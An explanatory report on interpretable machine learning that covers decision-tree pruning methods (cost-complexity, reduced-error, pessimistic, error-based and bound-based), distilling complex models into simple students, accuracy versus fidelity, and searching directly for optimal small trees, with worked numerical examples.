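# Models that are interpretable by construction: pruned trees, interpretable convolutional networks and simple copies of complex models

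## What makes a model interpretable by construction?

Interpretable machine learning studies models whose workings people can understand. A model here is a procedure that turns an input, such as a patient's test results or a photograph, into an output, such as a risk score or a label. A training algorithm uses examples to set the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network gave a particular answer. A short decision tree, by contrast, is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and a reader can follow any decision from top to bottom.

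The survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) divides methods by when they provide interpretability. A model is intrinsically interpretable if people can understand it from its own structure and parameters, without a second model to explain it. A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to a model that was trained without regard to readability, such as a method that colours the pixels that most affected the output. A decision tree computes its output by applying the tests written in it, so an explanation read directly from those tests cannot misrepresent the computation. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

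Understanding can also be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. A model can allow local understanding without global understanding. In a balanced tree with 500 leaves, for example, each prediction takes about nine questions, which a reader can check in a minute, but nobody can hold all 500 outcomes in mind and say what the tree does in general.

### Trees, linear models and filters

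Each internal node of a decision tree tests one feature (one column of the data, such as age), and each leaf at the bottom holds an answer. The usual training algorithms grow a tree greedily from the top. At each node they try every available question, keep the one that best separates the classes in the training data, and then repeat the search inside each of the two resulting groups. "Best" means the largest drop in impurity, a number that is zero when a group contains only one class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. One common choice is the Gini impurity,

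$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group.

Suppose a node holds ten patients, five ill and five well. Its impurity is $1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The question "older than 60?" splits them into a group of four, all ill, and a group of six, one ill and five well. The first group has impurity 0 and the second $1 - (1/6)^2 - (5/6)^2 \approx 0.28$, so the average weighted by group size is about 0.17. The question "high blood pressure?" gives two groups of five, one with three ill patients and one with two. Each has impurity 0.48, so the average is also 0.48. Age lowers the impurity by 0.33 and blood pressure by only 0.02, so the algorithm picks age. It stops splitting a group when the group is pure or when it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of examples in a leaf. It never revisits a choice, so it passes over a question that separates the patients poorly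 by itself but would have made two excellent follow-up questions possible.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d.$$

Logistic regression passes the same sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability. The weight $w_i$ (also called a coefficient) is the change in the sum when feature $i$ rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Du and colleagues caution that weights can mislead when features have different scales. For example, changing the unit of income from thousands of dollars to dollars makes its weight a thousand times smaller. A linear model is sparse if most of its weights are zero. The lasso, a standard training method, produces sparse models by penalizing the absolute size of the weights.

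Convolutional neural networks, which mostly process images, are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that detects a pattern. For example, a three-by-three filter might have $-1$ down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On an image patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, its response is $3 \times 1 - 3 \times 0 = 3$. On a patch of even brightness, its response is 0. The network slides the filter across the whole image and records the response at every position in a grid called a feature map. The feature map for this filter has high values along vertical edges where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

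A person can tell what that filter detects from its nine numbers, but this doesn't work for filters in later layers, because they take earlier feature maps as input instead of pixels. Du and colleagues report that units in the middle layers tend to detect object parts such as faces and legs, and that one unit may respond to both human and animal faces. A disentangled representation would remove this overlap because each unit would stand for one distinguishable factor, such as one object part.

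### Two routes to a readable model

Du and colleagues describe two ways to build a model that people can understand as a whole. Developers can constrain the model during training, or train a complex model first and extract a simple one from it.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the first route as an optimisation problem. In slightly shortened form, training looks for the model $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ that minimises

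$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f).$$

The first term is the average error on the training examples $z_i$. The second penalises the model for being hard to interpret, and the constant $C$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. A hard limit, such as "at most ten leaves", can be used with the penalty or instead of it. What counts as hard to interpret depends on the field. Du and colleagues' examples of constraints include a penalty on the number of features, a rule that the output may only rise (or only fall) as a given feature rises, pruning a tree by replacing subtrees with leaves, and an extra loss term that pushes a network's filters towards recognisable objects. They expect such constraints to reduce accuracy somewhat, but Rudin and colleagues dispute that this is true in general.

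The second route is called mimic learning, model extraction or distillation. A simple model, the student, is trained to copy a complex one, the teacher. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) describes the basic method, which is to draw many inputs $x$, run the teacher $f$ on each to get a label $y = f(x)$, and fit a decision tree to those pairs. The student learns from the teacher's labels instead of the true ones, and since the teacher can label any input, the amount of training data has no fixed limit. Du and colleagues hope that a close enough copy keeps most of the teacher's accuracy.

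They count both routes as intrinsic interpretability. That label is right for the student but easy to misread as a claim about the teacher. If a hospital discards the teacher and runs the student, it has a model that its staff can read. If it keeps running the teacher and uses the student to explain the teacher's outputs, the student is a post-hoc explanation and may misdescribe the teacher. Rudin and colleagues object to this second use.

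### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy therefore needs two scores. Accuracy is how often the student gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the teacher's answer, correct or not, on a stated set of inputs. With two classes there are four cases, shown here with invented counts for 100 test inputs.

| Teacher | Student | Inputs | Adds to student's accuracy | Adds to fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
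| right | right | 80 | yes | yes |
| right | wrong | 10 | no | no |
| wrong | wrong | 6 | no | yes |
| wrong | right | 4 | yes | no |

The teacher's accuracy is 90%, the student's is 84%, and fidelity is 86%. The loss in accuracy, meaning the accuracy of the unconstrained model minus that of the readable one on the same data, is six points. The third row shows most clearly how fidelity and accuracy differ. There the student repeats six of the teacher's errors, which is useful if it is meant to describe the teacher but harmful if it is meant to replace it. Neither score determines the other. With a 90% accurate teacher and 86% fidelity, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on where the 14 disagreements fall.

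Experiments in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network support this. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when it has the capacity to match them perfectly. When the two have the same architecture, the imperfect student may even do better on unseen data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also never found full agreement, though higher fidelity was associated with larger gains from copying. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the teacher and the student's performance. These students were not designed to be interpretable, but a small tree has far less capacity than a network, so there is little reason to expect it to match its teacher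 more closely. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that a more faithful copy often has to be more complex.

### Three senses of "readable"

This report has so far relied on the word "readable" without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers call models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguishes three properties.

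A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton adds that a tree's simulatability may depend on either its total number of nodes or the length of one path from root to leaf, since the number of nodes can grow much faster than the path length.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model on anonymous or heavily engineered features fails this requirement. Lipton doubts that weights can be interpreted reliably even when the features are familiar. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

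Lipton applies the term "algorithmic transparency" to the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and Billa and colleagues later applied the term to how a trained model produces its output. Their standard example is k-nearest neighbours, which makes predictions by looking up the most similar stored examples.

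*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model automatically has the other two properties. Under Lipton's definitions, however, a simulatable model need not be decomposable. A tree with five leaves over anonymised columns is easy to step through, but its questions mean nothing to the person doing it. Conversely, a linear model with 200 named features has meaningful parts but is too large to work through by hand. Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or a high-dimensional linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

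Simulatability is the easiest of the three to test on people. Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants online for *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried. Each participant used worksheets to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand, then predicted what would happen if one input changed slightly. Random guesses would have been right half the time.

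| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

Most people in the field would predict this order, and the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the models were tiny and trained on artificial data with two to five features, and people still got almost a quarter of the answers on the trees wrong. The features were labelled only with letters, so the study does not test decomposability. It does suggest that people can simulate decision trees only to a degree, even under easy conditions.

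### Why size is a poor common measure

User studies are slow, so most papers measure the model's size instead. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists the usual proxies: the number of non-zero weights for a linear model, depth for a tree, and the number of conditions for a set of rules. Papers on trees also count leaves or nodes.

These counts are reasonable within one class of model, but they measure different things in different classes, and even one tree has several sizes. A balanced tree with 16 leaves has 15 tests, 31 nodes and a depth of four. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) treats each path from root to leaf as a rule, which gives the same tree 64 conditions. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) plots coefficients, leaves and rules on a single axis called "model size", where this tree would be the same size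 as a linear model with 16 non-zero coefficients. Which of the two is simpler depends on what the reader wants to know. To get a prediction, the reader of the tree answers four questions, while the reader of the linear model does 16 multiplications and adds the results. To learn what one feature does, the reader of the linear model looks up one number, while in the tree that feature may appear at several nodes and matter differently at each.

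Two papers each propose a common unit for measuring the complexity of different types of model. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) defines "decision complexity" as the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. In its examples, this is the number of nodes for a tree, the total number of nodes across all trees for a random forest (an ensemble of trees that vote), and the number of features for a linear model. The count for a tree includes every node, although any one prediction follows a single path, which is the ambiguity that Lipton pointed out. Slack and colleagues count the operations a model performs on a given input. In one of their trees, an input that stops at depth five takes 17 operations and one that stops at depth ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees. The counts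 for logistic regression and neural networks did not overlap, so the study cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the model type.

Billa and colleagues count coefficients only to compare linear models with each other and nodes only to compare trees with each other, and they do not rank one family's interpretability against the other's. Even within one family, a smaller count does not guarantee a more interpretable model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that a shorter rule is not always easier to interpret than a longer one that covers the same cases. Such counts are pointless for images, where Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find a classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

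## How does pruning make a decision tree readable?

Pruning replaces a subtree with a single leaf, which predicts the most common class among the cases that reach it. Quinlan, in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, complained that tree-building programs often produce accurate trees that are too complex for experts to understand. Researchers also prune for accuracy, because a tree that fits its training data perfectly often does worse on new cases than a smaller one. Pruning for accuracy makes a tree smaller, but not always small enough to read, because a method that stops cutting when accuracy stops improving may leave five leaves or fifty.

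### Why a fully grown tree is too large

Without a limit, the usual algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single class or no question can separate the cases that remain. Frank (2000), in *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists*, points out that training data are a finite random sample and so contain some patterns that arose by chance. The algorithm builds these into the tree along with the real ones. The risk is greatest near the bottom, where each question is chosen using only a few cases and some feature will often separate them by chance.

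A fully grown tree can predict worse than no tree at all. Suppose 70% of patients are well, 30% are ill, and none of the recorded features is related to the illness. Always answering "well" is right 70% of the time. A fully grown tree memorises the training patients, so its answers for new patients are effectively random draws in the same 70:30 ratio. It correctly answers "well" for 49% of patients ($0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$) and "ill" for 9% ($0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$), so it is right only 58% of the time. Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1997), in *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees*, found three medical data sets on which unpruned trees made more errors than always guessing the most common class.

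An algorithm could try to avoid this by stopping early, for example when no question lowers the impurity by some minimum amount. It would then have to evaluate each question without considering what later questions could add. Esposito and colleagues give an example with eight points. The points (2, 2), (3, 3), (−2, −2) and (−3, −3), whose coordinates have the same sign, belong to the class "plus", and (−2, 2), (−3, 3), (2, −2) and (3, −3) belong to "minus". Any single question about one coordinate splits the points into two evenly mixed groups, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the algorithm stops at the root. Yet a tree that splits on the sign of the first coordinate and then on the sign of the second classifies all eight points correctly with four leaves.

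An algorithm that grows the whole tree before pruning can evaluate the first question by how useful the questions below it turn out to be. This is the main argument for pruning over stopping early, but it doesn't guarantee a good tree. In the example, every first question looks equally useless, so the algorithm may pick a bad one and grow a tree that captures no real pattern. Pruning should then reduce that tree to its root.

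### Cost-complexity pruning

Breiman and colleagues introduced cost-complexity pruning in 1984 as part of CART, a system for growing classification and regression trees. The method charges a fixed price $\alpha$ for each leaf and looks for the pruned tree $T$ that minimises

$$R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong and $|T|$ is its number of leaves. When $\alpha$ is zero, nothing beats the full tree. As $\alpha$ rises, more and more subtrees cost more than they save. The subtree $T_t$ below a node $t$ stops being worth its price when $\alpha$ reaches

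$$\alpha_t = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}.$$

Here $R(t)$ is the error that $t$ would contribute as a leaf, and $R(T_t)$ is the error that its subtree contributes now. The numerator is the extra training error from cutting, and the denominator is the reduction in the number of leaves. The algorithm cuts the tree at the node with the smallest $\alpha_t$, recalculates the values for the nodes above it, and repeats until only the root is left.

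For example, a tree grown on 1,000 training cases might have a root with two children, A and B. Node A has two leaves, with 60 and 40 errors. Node B has a leaf with 30 errors and a node C, whose two leaves have 10 and 16 errors.

| Node | Errors as a leaf | Errors of its subtree | Leaves in its subtree | $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 26 | 2 | 0.004 |
| A | 110 | 100 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Root | 400 | 156 | 5 | 0.061 |
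| B | 190 | 56 | 3 | 0.067 |

The algorithm cuts C first because it has the smallest value, 0.004: cutting it adds four errors in 1,000 and removes one leaf. B's value then rises to $(190-60)/1000 = 0.130$ and the root's to $(400-160)/3000 = 0.080$. A's value is still 0.010, so the algorithm cuts A next. The root's value is then $(400-170)/2000 = 0.115$, which is below B's 0.130, so the last cut is at the root and removes all the remaining splits at once.

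| Price per leaf | Leaves | Training errors |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.004 | 5 | 156 |
| 0.004 to 0.010 | 4 | 160 |
| 0.010 to 0.115 | 3 | 170 |
| above 0.115 | 1 | 400 |

The sequence skips the tree with two leaves. That tree would make 300 errors, and whatever the penalty per leaf, either the three-leaf tree or the single leaf has a lower total of errors and penalties. A user who wants exactly two leaves can't get them from this method. Esposito and colleagues describe an alternative by Bohanec and Bratko, who look for the smallest pruned tree whose training error stays within a limit that the user sets. With a limit of 30%, their method would return the two-leaf tree. Bohanec and Bratko want a short description that is accurate enough, even if a larger tree would predict better.

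We cannot use training error to choose the penalty per leaf, because the full tree always has the fewest training errors. Breiman and colleagues use cross-validation instead. They divide the training data into, say, ten parts, grow a tree on nine, prune it with a given penalty and test it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has served once as the test set. To estimate the error of the three-leaf tree above, they would prune the ten trees using the geometric mean of the two penalties between which the three-leaf tree is the best choice, $\sqrt{0.010 \times 0.115} \approx 0.034$, and average their errors. Esposito and colleagues object that there is no theoretical basis for assuming that ten different trees, pruned with this penalty, have the same true error as the tree being evaluated.

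Such estimates are also noisy, and several trees may be about equally good. Under the one-standard-error rule, the user therefore chooses the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the best tree has an error rate $e$ on $N$ separate cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/N}$. Suppose the trees with five, four, three and one leaves make 98, 95, 101 and 202 errors on 500 new cases. The four-leaf tree has the lowest error rate, 19.0%, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The three-leaf tree's error rate of 20.2% is below the limit of about 20.8%, so the user chooses that tree. It has one leaf fewer to read, and its measured accuracy is 1.2 points lower, a difference that may be only noise.

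### Reduced-error and pessimistic pruning

Quinlan's reduced-error pruning sets aside some cases before growing the tree and uses them, instead of a penalty per leaf, to check each node from the bottom up. A node becomes a leaf if it would then make no more errors on these cases than its subtree does. Suppose that, among the same 500 new cases, C's two leaves make 18 errors and C would make 15 as a leaf. The algorithm then turns C into a leaf. A's leaves make 54 errors and A would make 60 as a leaf, so the algorithm keeps A's question. The result is the four-leaf tree with 95 errors.

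Esposito and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the most accurate pruned tree on the set-aside cases and, if several tie, the smallest of them. The proof works because a tree's errors are the sum of its branches' errors, so the best choice within each branch is also best for the whole tree. But the method ignores the evidence from the training cases. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, note that it always removes a subtree that no set-aside case reaches. This can remove a real but rare exception. They also note that researchers use the name "reduced error pruning" for several algorithms, because Quinlan's description was ambiguous. One version repeatedly cuts whichever node improves accuracy most, and can miss the most accurate tree.

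Setting cases aside also leaves fewer for growing the tree. Quinlan's pessimistic pruning avoids this by using the training cases twice and correcting for the fact that the tree already fits them. It adds half an error for each leaf, so a subtree with $e$ training errors and $L$ leaves counts as having $e' = e + L/2$. The algorithm replaces the subtree if the node's own corrected count as a leaf is at most

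$$e' + \sqrt{\frac{e'(n - e')}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases that reach the node. Suppose 190 of the 1,000 cases reach C in the example. Its subtree counts as 27 errors, the square root adds 4.8, and C as a leaf counts as 30.5, so the algorithm cuts it. If 520 cases reach A, the limit there is 110.0 and A as a leaf counts as 110.5. A survives by half an error. Esposito and colleagues find no theoretical justification for the half-error correction. In practice it works as another price per leaf, which suits some problems better than others.

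C4.5, Quinlan's later tree-building program, uses error-based pruning. For a leaf with $e$ errors among $n$ training cases, it calculates how high the true error rate $U$ could plausibly be. $U$ is the rate at which the chance of seeing $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases equals a chosen confidence level. At a level of 25%, a leaf that holds one correctly classified case gets $U = 0.75$, because a rule that is wrong three times in four would get a single case right a quarter of the time.

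This penalizes small leaves. For example, a node might hold 20 cases, 19 of one class and one of the other. A subtree separates the odd case using three leaves, which hold 12, 7 and 1 cases and make no training errors. Their predicted errors, $nU$, are about 1.3, 1.3 and 0.75, or 3.3 in total. A single leaf would make one training error, but its predicted number is lower, about 2.6, so C4.5 replaces the subtree with the leaf. C4.5 can also replace a subtree with its largest branch, which removes a useless question from the middle of the tree and keeps the useful ones below.

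The calculation treats the cases in a leaf as a random sample, although the algorithm chose the leaf's boundaries to fit those same cases. Quinlan considered this estimate far more pessimistic than the half-error correction. Greater pessimism should lead to heavier pruning, but Esposito and colleagues observed lighter pruning. They explain that the pessimism raises the error estimates for both the node and its branch, so much of the effect cancels out.

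### Pruning by a bound on future error

Learning theory offers a less arbitrary penalty. A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with high probability, a model's true error is below a number calculated from its training error, the number of training cases and the flexibility of its model class. One measure of flexibility is the growth function, the largest number of different ways that models in the class can label $m$ cases. If there are two possible labels, a single leaf can label a set of cases in only two ways. Large trees can label the same cases in many more ways, so a good fit from a large tree is weaker evidence of a real pattern.

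*Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2022) limits the VC dimension of a tree, which is the largest number of cases that trees of its shape can label in every possible way. For a tree with $L$ leaves and $\ell$ numerical features, the VC dimension grows no faster than $L \log(L\ell)$. This bound grows only slightly faster than the number of leaves, which gives some theoretical support for penalising leaves. Before this paper and the conference paper that preceded it, researchers knew such limits only for trees with yes-or-no features.

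The algorithm computes the bound for the whole tree. It then tries replacing each internal node with its left subtree, its right subtree or a leaf, and computes the bound for each resulting tree. It keeps the replacement with the lowest bound if that bound is no higher than the current tree's, and repeats until no replacement qualifies. An older method by Kearns and Mansour also uses the growth function but checks each node once, from the bottom up.

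The bounds are too loose to use as they stand. Kearns and Mansour's method contains a constant that should be greater than 1, but Leboeuf and colleagues had to use cross-validation to search for a workable value between $10^{-20}$ and 1. For their own method, they tuned one constant on a wine data set and kept it for all the other data sets. The size of the penalty is therefore still set by experiment, although theory determines how it depends on the tree.

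### What pruning does to accuracy

Esposito and colleagues ran 3,375 pruning experiments with six methods, some in several variants. They divided most data sets at random 25 times, with 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing. Methods that needed separate pruning cases took them from the 70%. To see how much pruning was possible, they also pruned each tree to fit the test set as well as it could. The unpruned trees ranged from 1.5 times the size of these ideal trees (on the Iris flower data) to more than 10 times their size (on heart-disease data from Switzerland).

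Pruning generally did not lower accuracy. It tended to raise it where one class dominated, as in the Swiss heart-disease data, where only 6.5% of cases belonged to the smaller of the two classes. Where no class dominated, pruning mostly made trees smaller without making them more accurate. Accuracy fell most clearly on an artificial problem of recognising digits on a display, with ten equally common classes. Almost every method that set cases aside for pruning did significantly worse there than no pruning, because there were already few cases for learning such a complex pattern. Results could differ even between similar datasets. Pruning improved accuracy on heart-disease data from Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach but made no significant difference on data from Cleveland with the same features.

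Reduced-error pruning and the one-standard-error rule tended to cut too much, while C4.5's error-based pruning tended to cut too little. Cost-complexity pruning without the one-standard-error rule did about as well as pessimistic and error-based pruning. The one-standard-error rule with cross-validation lowered accuracy most often.

Mingers had earlier found an advantage for methods that use a separate pruning set, but Esposito and colleagues did not. They attribute the disagreement to Mingers giving those methods extra cases that the others never saw, whereas Esposito and colleagues gave every method the same data. Theirs is the fairer test when data are scarce. However, they caution that their random test sets overlap, so the results of their significance tests apply more to these data sets than to new ones.

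More recently, Leboeuf and colleagues grew trees of up to 75 leaves on 25 public data sets, using 85% of the cases for training and 15% for testing, and repeated this 25 times. The table gives averages over all data sets. In the last row, pruning used the test cases themselves, so its accuracy is an upper limit that no real method could be expected to reach.

| Pruning method | Leaves | Test accuracy |
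|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 78.5% |
| Cost-complexity | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| Reduced-error | 7.3 | 79.2% |
| Kearns and Mansour's bound | 15.6 | 80.2% |
| Leboeuf and colleagues' bound | 12.0 | 80.0% |
| Best possible on the test cases | 7.1 | 85.6% |

Pruning with the new bound removed two thirds of the leaves and raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, while cost-complexity pruning removed five sixths and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Leboeuf and colleagues conclude that people should avoid cost-complexity pruning unless they really need a smaller tree. But for a reader who has to understand the tree, a loss of 0.7 points may be worth accepting to go from 37 leaves to six. Reduced-error pruning looks even better, since it reached nearly the same size with higher accuracy than the unpruned tree.

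Results varied widely around these averages. Cost-complexity pruning lowered accuracy on 18 of the 25 data sets, including all eight on which the unpruned tree already scored above 90%. On the Yeast data, which have ten classes, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 35.2%. On a fertility data set with 100 cases and two classes, it rose from 76.3% to 88.0%. This fits the pattern in the older experiments, where pruning helped most when the full tree had fitted noise and lowered accuracy when the leaves it removed described real differences.

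The way Leboeuf and colleagues chose $\alpha$ may also have made cost-complexity pruning look worse than it is. They found the best $\alpha$ in each of five cross-validation rounds and averaged the five values, so one large value can dominate the average. In the worked example, if the best value were 0.004 in four rounds and 0.115 in the fifth, the average would be 0.026. This would cut A as well as C, even though the best value in four of the five rounds would keep A.

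Balcan and Sharma (2024), in *Learning accurate and interpretable decision trees*, propose choosing such settings using several related data sets instead of one. A hospital group, for example, could tune $\alpha$ on data from some of its clinics and use the result at the others. They derive limits on how many data sets this takes, for both cost-complexity and pessimistic pruning. They also tune growing and pruning together, with an objective that rewards small size as well as accuracy, and report trees that are smaller and more accurate. The approach assumes several data sets from a common source, but many users have only a single table of data.

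### Why pruned trees grow with more data

Elomaa and Kääriäinen report Oates and Jensen's finding that the size of pruned trees keeps rising in proportion to the number of training cases, even after accuracy has stopped improving. If pruning removed everything that came from chance, a tree would stop growing once it had captured the real pattern.

Oates and Jensen's explanation is that reduced-error pruning considers a node only after it has finished pruning below that node. That earlier pruning can only lower the subtree's errors on the set-aside cases, while the number of errors the node would make as a leaf stays the same. This biases the comparison towards keeping the subtree.

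Suppose 40 set-aside cases reach a node, 24 positive and 16 negative, and the questions below it are pure noise. If the node were a leaf, it would predict "positive" and make 16 errors. Ten small subtrees below the node receive four cases each. Nine do no better than a leaf, so the algorithm replaces them with leaves that predict "positive". The tenth, by chance, separates its one negative case from its three positive ones, so the algorithm keeps it. The whole subtree now makes 15 errors, one fewer than a single leaf would, so the algorithm also keeps the node and every question on the path to the tenth subtree. A larger tree has more subtrees, and so more chances for one to reduce errors by luck.

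Elomaa and Kääriäinen question some of the assumptions in this analysis, such as that positive cases are equally common in every part of the subtree. With fewer assumptions, they still find that the probability of pruning a node that fits pure noise has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the tree grows. Collecting more data can therefore make the tree harder to understand without making it more accurate. A fixed maximum number of leaves prevents this, but the methods above do not impose one.

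### Size, shape and human readers

Two user studies, summarised by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, provide evidence that people find smaller trees easier. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a strong correlation between having few leaves and how well users understood a tree. Zhou and colleagues (2018) modelled users' ratings of how interpretable different trees were, and trees with fewer leaves were rated as more interpretable. These ratings measure how well people think they understand a tree. That may differ from what they can do with it, which is what Slack and colleagues tested.

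Zhou and colleagues also found that, among trees with the same number of leaves, users rated deep ones as more interpretable than shallow ones. A plausible reason is that deep trees can be easier to follow and require fewer questions for the average case. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every case goes through three questions. The deepest possible tree with eight leaves is a chain, which a person can read from top to bottom like a checklist. At each question, some cases reach a leaf and the rest go on to the next question. The longest path has seven questions, but if half of the remaining cases reach a leaf at each step, the average case needs only about two.

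Pruning replaces a subtree with a leaf, which can never lengthen a path, so a pruned tree is at most as deep as the original. It can become deep only relative to its number of leaves, and none of the cost-complexity, reduced-error, pessimistic or error-based criteria favors such trees. This casts doubt on Du and colleagues' claim, for which they cite Quinlan's *Simplifying Decision Trees*, that pruning encourages "long and deep trees" over wide, balanced ones. Zhou and colleagues' participants preferred the long, deep shape. In the worked example, cutting C reduces the longest path from three questions to two and leaves a perfectly balanced tree. Cutting A then makes the tree lopsided. The order of the cuts depends only on how many errors each one adds.

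Kearns and Mansour's penalty increases with the length of the path from the root to the node, so, other things being equal, it favours cutting deep subtrees. Pruning can leave a long, thin branch, for example when a subtree that performs well by chance prevents every question above it from being removed, but that branch describes noise. Someone who wants a deep tree with few leaves has to search for one directly, because pruning can only keep or remove questions that the greedy algorithm has already added.

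## Can a small tree be searched for directly?

Because pruning can't add questions, it may miss a good small tree that starts differently from the greedy one. Suppose each of the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, A and B, occurs in 25 patients, and a patient is ill when exactly one of the two is "yes". This is the exclusive-or pattern from the earlier example with eight points. A third feature, C, is "yes" for 60% of the ill patients and 40% of the well ones, whatever their values of A and B. No question about A or B alone lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5, but a question about C lowers it to 0.48, so the greedy algorithm starts with C. With one more level of questions, the greedy tree can't exceed 60% accuracy, whereas a four-leaf tree that uses A and then B classifies every patient correctly.

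A deeper greedy tree might test A and B on both branches below C, and it would then be right every time, with eight leaves. But a method that only turns nodes into leaves can't reduce this tree to the four-leaf one, because C is at the root. C4.5 could, by replacing the whole tree with one of its branches, but only if the greedy algorithm happened to test A and B below C.

### What the search minimises

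The alternative is to say what counts as the best small tree and search for it among all trees. The usual objective is

$$\min_{T}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[T(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda\, S(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{depth}(T) \le d.$$

The first term is the share of the $N$ training cases that the tree $T$ gets wrong, $S(T)$ is its number of leaves, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. Cost-complexity pruning minimises the same kind of sum, but only over pruned versions of one greedy tree. In the example, $\lambda = 0.01$, so an extra leaf must correct more than 1% of the training cases to lower the score. The tree on A and B scores 0.04, a tree that splits only on C scores 0.42, and a single leaf scores 0.51.

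Searching all trees also removes the need for impurity. Suppose a node holds 80 well and 20 ill patients, and a question separates 50 of the well patients from the rest. Well patients are the majority in both groups, so the tree makes 20 errors with or without the question. A greedy algorithm that counted errors would measure no benefit. Greedy algorithms use impurity because it does fall, from 0.32 to 0.24. A search that scores complete trees can count errors directly. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of greedy and optimal trees so far, found that optimal trees trained to make the fewest errors did significantly better on new cases than those trained for the lowest impurity.

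Searching for a small tree directly is difficult because there are so many candidates. With only ten yes-or-no features and a depth limit of four, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*). Finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Breiman and colleagues considered optimal trees when they designed CART but found them computationally infeasible at the time.

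### How the search avoids most trees

The fastest exact methods combine dynamic programming with branch and bound. Dynamic programming breaks the task into subproblems, each consisting of a set of cases and the number of levels of questions still allowed. The best tree for a subproblem is either a leaf or a question followed by the best tree for each of the two resulting groups. The algorithm can solve the two groups separately because their errors and leaves add up. The same subproblem also comes up repeatedly. For example, asking about A and then B produces the same "A yes, B no" group as asking about B and then A. So the algorithm solves each subproblem once and stores the answer.

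Branch and bound tracks two bounds on the score for each subproblem. The upper bound is the score of the best solution found so far, and the lower bound is a score that no solution can beat. Suppose there are 100 training cases, the penalty per leaf $\lambda$ is 0.01, and a group of 20 cases includes three ill patients. Making the group a leaf gives a score of $0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04$, which is the upper bound. Any split needs at least two leaves, so the lower bound is 0.02, and the algorithm has to keep searching. If the group had only one ill patient, the leaf would score 0.02 and no split could do better, so the algorithm would stop there. A larger penalty lets the algorithm stop at more groups, which makes the search faster.

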